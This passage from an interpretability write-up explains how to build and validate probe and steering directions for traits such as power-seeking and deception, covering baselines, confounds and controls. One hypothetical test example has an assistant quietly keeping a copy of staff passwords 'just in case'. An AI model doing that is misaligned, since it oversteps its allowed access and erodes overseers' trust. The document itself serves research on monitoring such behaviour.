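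A higher power-seeking reading after training is poor evidence that the model has started to seek power. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the models on several datasets and measured how their activations shifted along the seven directions. A single pattern, in which harmlessness and helpfulness fell while power-seeking rose, explained 78.6% of the variation. After they corrected for the overlap between directions, one pattern still explained 56.9%. In Llama and Gemma, training on harmless math problems shifted the activations in almost the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, but less far. Nghiem and colleagues advise against treating the seven directions as separate probes.

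*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) provides some evidence against a single axis of bad character. It uses eight directions, for traits such as evil, callousness and dishonesty, to compare two kinds of training text that teach the same false facts. One kind scored higher on sycophancy for all seven facts and on dishonesty for four, but tended to score lower on evil and callousness. If all eight directions measured only one general trait, the scores should have risen or fallen together. The directions could still share a component, because it would cancel out of the comparison if both kinds of text had the same amount of it.

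Steering results suggest that such a component can dominate. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) compared a vector for following moral rules with one for producing the most welfare. Prompting for either framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, but the two vectors had similar effects on both scores. If a researcher had tested one vector only on its own framework, the improvement would have looked specific to that framework. A power-seeking vector could also look specific if the researcher measures only power-seeking.

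### An experiment to compare the baselines

No published study seems to have compared declining, power-free and default answers as baselines for power-seeking. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) has a useful design for such a comparison. It trains vectors with seven prompt variations, then compares the vectors' directions and effects.

The researcher could write a few hundred questions that offer a model more authority, then collect one set of power-seeking answers to use in every comparison. Only the baseline would change between comparisons. The model, layer, token positions and vector length would stay the same.

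The experiment should include a fourth baseline that discusses power without wanting or shunning it, such as "At present you approve leave, and the software allows either arrangement." In the invented example, these answers would average (0, 0, 1, 0), and subtracting that average would leave (1, 0, 0, 0), the feature for wanting power. The researcher should also collect some power-seeking answers in the assistant's usual voice, because a model that politely asks for more control may matter most. Subtracting the default baseline from these answers would show how much of the direction originally found with that baseline comes from the voice.

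A single rating of the steered answers isn't enough to distinguish the effects that each baseline should have. On the scale in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), an answer that clearly rejects power scores 0 and one that strongly seeks it scores 10. A remark about Friday's night shift does neither, so it has no obvious place on this scale. Separate ratings for seeking power, declining it, mentioning it and sounding like the assistant would distinguish these effects.

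The researcher should then steer with vectors for rival traits, such as rudeness and wanting money, built in the same way. If the rudeness vector increases power-seeking as much as the power-seeking vector does, the power-seeking vector probably works through something the two share. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes a further test, in which the researcher removes one vector's projection onto another and steers again. If power-seeking disappears when the part along rudeness is removed, the effect depended on that part. If it persists, the vector contains something more specific.

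Until someone runs this experiment, answers that discuss power neutrally look like the best baseline for a probe, since most text about authority doesn't involve seeking it. For steering, a baseline of answers that decline power makes sense if the aim is a model that hands authority back. The researcher should then check that the model still uses the authority it is supposed to have, for example by approving leave when that is its job.

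## Checking whether the baseline has shaped the direction

In the invented examples so far, the features were visible, so it was easy to see what each baseline left in the direction. In a real model, a researcher has to infer this from how the direction behaves. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work, which needs only the activations used to compute the direction, and end with steering at several layers.

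### Compare directions from several baselines

One check is to compute the direction with at least three baselines and the same target set, then compare the cosines between the resulting directions. Even if the baselines are equivalent, these cosines will be below 1 because each direction comes from a limited sample. One can measure this noise by randomly splitting the target set and each baseline into halves and computing a direction from each half. The cosine between the two directions from the same baseline shows how much agreement to expect when only the sample changes.

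Directions from different baselines should also come from different halves. If both use the same target examples, they share the quirks of those examples, which raises their cosine. For baselines $A$ and $B$ and halves 1 and 2, this formula roughly corrects for the noise:

$$\cos(v_A, v_B) \approx \frac{\cos(v_{A1}, v_{B2})}{\sqrt{\cos(v_{A1}, v_{A2})\,\cos(v_{B1}, v_{B2})}}$$

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for power-seeking, and three features matter: wanting power, authority as a topic, and the assistant's usual voice. The features are at right angles and have length 1. Power-seeking answers average (1, 1, 1), web text (0, 0, 0), everyday assistant answers (0, 0, 1), and neutral answers about authority (0, 1, 1). Subtracting each of the three baselines from the power-seeking average gives the directions (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). If sampling adds a random error with a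 squared length of 0.1 to each half's direction, the cosines between halves are as follows.

| Baseline | Web text | Everyday answers | Neutral answers about authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Everyday answers | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Neutral answers about authority | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Directions computed with the same baseline have cosines of at least 0.91 with each other, and directions computed with different baselines have cosines of at most 0.78, so the choice of baseline matters. The cosines don't show which baseline is best. If all nine cosines were about equal, either the choice would hardly matter or all three baselines would leave the same confound in the direction. If the cosines for the same baseline were low, the researcher would need more examples before going on.

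*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute a direction. With 5 to 30 examples, noise hid any difference between them. Braun's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compares directions from random subsets with a direction from 500 pairs. For most of the 36 behaviors, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. This overstates the stability, because each subset is part of the 500. If the errors are random, a cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs implies a cosine of about 0.86 between two separate sets of 150.

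A stable direction can still be wrong. Ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most behaviors when the prompts included an instruction to show or avoid the behavior and the activations came from just before the answer. But if the same instruction appears in every pair, its wording is a confound that remains even with more data, and comparing split halves won't detect it.

### Score text that has the confound but not the concept

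The next check tests a specific difference between the two sets, other than the behavior, that may have shaped the direction. Reading a sample of both sets and comparing their lengths, opening words, topics and sources will often reveal one.

Splitting the direction into parts can suggest other unintended differences that the baseline may have introduced. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* trains a sparse autoencoder with only 16 features on the differences between paired activations. In one experiment, the target set was PubMedQA, a collection of questions about biomedical research, and the baseline was everyday instructions from Alpaca. In the later of two layers tested in Qwen2.5-7B, the method found parts for cell-signaling terms, medical treatment, disease, and framing a topic as research. The research framing probably comes from the source of the questions, so someone who wanted a direction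 for medicine would have reason to suspect that part.

To test how coherent the parts were, the researchers steered the model on 128 general instructions and had another model name the main concept that each steered answer introduced. At that layer, the average similarity between these names was 0.205 for the original difference in means and 0.329 for the four parts. Some of the gain came from selection, since the same filter also improved a random set of individual differences.

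That filter keeps only the parts that seem relevant to the target dataset. Someone checking a baseline should look at the discarded parts too, since an irrelevant part may be a confound.

Once the researcher suspects a confound, they collect new text that has the confound but not the concept, and plain text that has neither. In the power-seeking example, a ward manager's job description has only the topic of authority, (0, 1, 0), and a recipe written by the assistant has only the assistant's voice, (0, 0, 1). The table shows their scores on each direction.

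| Baseline | Power-seeking answer | Job description | Recipe from the assistant | Plain web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Everyday answers | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral answers about authority | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The job description scores a third of the way from plain text to power-seeking with the web-text baseline, and halfway with the everyday-answers baseline. These fractions are easier to compare than the raw scores because the directions have different lengths. They also cancel the offset that all activations share.

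A high score can also occur because the two features overlap, as the bridge and landmark features did earlier. This is probably the reason if the job description still scores high when the baseline has as much of the topic as the target set.

### Make the concept and the confound disagree

A stricter test compares text that has the concept but not the confound with text that has the confound but not the concept. The persona and compliance tests for deception probes do this, as does comparing answered harmful prompts with refused harmless ones.

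For power-seeking, the positive examples could show an assistant quietly keeping a copy of the staff passwords "just in case", with no discussion of who is in charge. This behavior is less blatant, so suppose these examples average (0.6, 0, 1). The negative examples are new neutral answers about authority, which average (0, 1, 1). The AUROCs below assume that scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The ordinary test compares the original kind of power-seeking answer with everyday answers.

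| Baseline | Ordinary test | Conflicting test |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Everyday answers | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Neutral answers about authority | 0.99 | 0.92 |

All three directions look excellent on the ordinary test, but two of them rank harmless discussions of authority above covert power-seeking. An AUROC near 1 means the concept outweighs the confound, and one near 0 means the reverse. A value near 0.5 is ambiguous. The first two directions contain equal amounts of the concept and the confound, and they would score exactly 0.5 if the covert answers showed the concept at full strength, (1, 0, 1).

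### Test whether the direction follows likelihood

The likelihood that a model gives to an answer confounds some of the deception probes, and it is easy to miss because it isn't visible in the text. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this likelihood explains much of what researchers take for correctness, safety or bias. The paper groups all the outputs that give the same answer into an answer basin and calls their total probability the basin's mass.

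Their main experiment reverses the usual link between correctness and probability. They trained some probes on pairs where the model strongly preferred the correct answer, and others on pairs where it strongly preferred a wrong one. In both cases, they labeled the correct answer as positive. They tested four Qwen and Gemma models on three datasets and compared the probes with a simple method that chose the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, probes trained on pairs where the model preferred the correct answer chose correct answers more often than this method, and the other probes chose them less often.

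They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to identify which answer in each pair the model preferred. The table shows how often each method chose the correct answer on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The middle column is for probes trained on the pairs with the largest differences in probability, whether or not either answer was correct.

| Model | Average log-probability | Probe from large differences | Probe from wrong answers only |
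|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 86.6% | 83.3% |

This is strong evidence that a probe can appear to detect correctness without any training on correct answers. It doesn't show that the models lack a separate representation of correctness. A model with some scientific knowledge will usually assign the correct answer a higher probability, so a probe that tracks probability will often pick that answer. If the wrong answer is more likely in every training pair, the correct answer is always the unlikely one, and training can't distinguish correctness from unlikelihood. A fairer test would train on equal numbers of pairs where the correct answer is more likely and pairs where the wrong one is. Some of the truth probes described earlier also ranked answers correctly when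 the wrong one was more likely, which counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis.

A power-seeking direction built against the model's default answers could also partly represent how unlikely a text is, since power-seeking answers are probably unlikely replies from a chat assistant. To check, the researcher can compute the model's log-probability for each text and see whether it predicts the text's score on the direction among texts that show no power-seeking. Including unlikely but harmless answers in the baseline, such as a reply in rhyme, should reduce the problem.

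Yu and colleagues found a similar reversal in steering. They built a vector from correct minus wrong answers and added it to Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety. This pushed the model further toward whichever answer it already preferred, correct or wrong. The same vector can therefore have opposite effects on different questions, which an average across questions would hide.

### Steer in both directions and count the side effects

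The steering test should use positive and negative multiples and report results for individual prompts. Ideally, the behavior increases steadily with the multiple. If positive and negative multiples both increase it, the intervention may be disturbing the model rather than controlling the concept. If only positive multiples have an effect, the direction may still be fine, because there is nothing to remove from text that lacks the concept.

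Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that a direction's average effect can hide large differences between questions. They built directions from two-answer questions in 40 datasets and used seven multiples of each, from −1.5 to 1.5, to steer two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they measured how quickly the model's preference for the matching answer increased with the multiple. This rate varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets the preference fell for almost half the questions.

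Part of the spread came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced "A" against "B" and "Yes" against "No" when building the directions, but some behaviors were still easier to steer when the matching answer was "Yes" or "B". Balancing removes the average difference between the words from the direction, but it doesn't make the model respond equally to that direction in every format. Researchers should therefore report the steering effect separately for each value of a known confound.

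How well steering worked depended more on the data than on the model. Behaviors that were easy to steer in Llama were usually easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Directions that worked under the original prompts also tended to work under changed prompts, though less well on average. The similarity between models is useful for comparing baselines, because a weakness in the contrast is likely to appear in more than one model.

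Steering with random vectors of equal length shows whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. This control is fairly easy to beat. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that around 86% to 94% of a random change to the activations has no effect on the output, and the rest produces scattered changes that don't push the output towards any concept. A stricter control is the difference between the averages of two random halves of the baseline, rescaled to the same length, because this vector lies in directions along which real activations vary. A vector for the suspected confound, like the rudeness vector suggested for power-seeking, is an even stricter control.

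The same paper helps explain why directions with low cosine similarity can have similar steering effects. Adding a random orthogonal vector of equal length to a direction lowers its cosine with the original to 0.71 but barely changes the steered trait. Differences between baselines may therefore matter much less for steering than for reading.

The researcher also needs to measure what the vector damages, because vectors of equal length can do different amounts of damage. Wang and colleagues, who steered models towards single words, compared their own vector with a control of the same length, built from the model's input representations of those words. On prompts that already suggested the target word, the control scored a third as high as their vector. On unrelated prompts, the control raised perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is, by 1.42, while their vector raised it by 0.08.

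Counting only whether the concept appears can make a direction look better than it is. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.42 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and a range of strengths. They sorted the answers into those that lacked the concept, those that showed it in a coherent answer to the prompt, and those that failed to address the prompt coherently. Difference-in-means vectors succeeded in only 16% to 22% of cases.

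That rate includes strengths that were much too low or too high, so it underestimates what a tuned vector can do. The best strength varied widely between concepts, so researchers comparing baselines should tune the strength for each baseline and then compare the rates of all three outcomes on new prompts.

### Why separation and steering can disagree

A direction can separate its training sets perfectly by chance, or because of a confound that doesn't affect the model's output. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that trained linear classifiers separated the activations almost completely, even for behaviors that were hard to steer. But these were the same 1,000 activations the classifiers had trained on, and each activation in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can usually separate even randomly labeled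 sets, so separation should be measured on new examples.

Even good separation on new text shows only that the concept is readable at that layer, not that later layers use it in the way the direction suggests. As an extreme example, *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes vectors in the outputs of attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that distinguish text with a concept from text without it. Adding these vectors makes the model express the concept less.

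The reverse can happen when a direction includes a feature that varies a lot but doesn't affect the behavior. Suppose the direction is (1, 1), where the first feature is the concept and the second has no effect on the output. If the second feature has a standard deviation of 5 within each set and the concept doesn't vary, the AUROC is only about 0.61. Adding the direction still adds a full unit of the concept, so it can steer well. In practice, the backtracking direction steered well but made a poor probe.

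Some measures of the training data do help predict reliable steering. Braun and colleagues studied 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 question pairs to build each direction and 500 questions to test it. About a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, with a range of 3% to 50% across behaviors. Two measures predicted larger effects and fewer reversals. One is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the overall direction. The other is the distance between the two sets along the direction, divided by their typical spread:

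$$d' = \frac{|m_T - m_B|}{\sqrt{(s_T^2 + s_B^2)/2}}$$

Here $m_T$ and $m_B$ are the average scores of the target set and the baseline, and $s_T$ and $s_B$ are their standard deviations.

The lengths of the vectors show the same pattern. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the behaviors that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. The ratio was larger for the hardest behaviors because differences pointing in conflicting directions largely canceled out. If all the differences for a behavior had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines, between each difference and the average, of about 0.5 for the easiest behaviors and less than 0.25 for the hardest.

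Neither measure distinguishes a concept from a confound, since a phrase that appears in every target text and no baseline text would improve both. The measures may also be poor guides to choosing between baselines for the same behavior. Adding instructions to the prompts increased the agreement between pairs, but no prompt type clearly steered better than the others. The measures seem more useful for predicting which behaviors are easy to steer.

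The evidence also comes from one model and one question format. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between separation and steering quality across 50 behaviors. It measured the size of the separation, while $d'$ also accounts for spread, and it rated steering by how strongly the answers showed the trait. Either difference could explain why the results conflict, so a high $d'$ shouldn't replace a steering test.

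### Repeat the checks at other tokens and layers

A baseline that works at one token may fail at another, as the refusal experiments suggest. Directions from different tokens can also differ for reasons unrelated to the baseline. Across the seven prompt types that Braun and colleagues tested, directions for the same behavior had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but similar average effects. Some directions came from the token just before the answer, where the model is predicting the answer, and others came from the answer itself, where it is predicting what follows. Researchers should therefore compare baselines at the same token before moving to another.

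Directions with similar average effects can also differ in which inputs they affect. The thesis found that most prompt types steered the same behaviors well but often had their largest effects on different questions, and a few pairs of prompt types had negatively correlated effects. If two baselines seem equally good, comparing their effects question by question may show that they work differently.

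Layers need to be checked in the same way. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) applies the model's final output step directly to a layer's activations and uses the accuracy of the resulting answers as its main predictor of successful steering. A layer can contain the information and still give wrong answers on this test, so a probe may work where steering fails. The paper also measures how strongly later layers amplify a tiny random change, because steering is harder to predict when the amplification is high. Its tests use only single-token answers, so the results may apply less well to behaviors such as deception that develop over a whole reply.

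The researcher should choose the layer and steering strength on one set of examples and report results on another, because the best of 30 layers will look good partly by luck. A baseline that passes the conflicting test at several neighboring layers is safer than one that passes at a single layer. If the ranking of the baselines changes across layers, the researcher should choose the baseline and the layer together.
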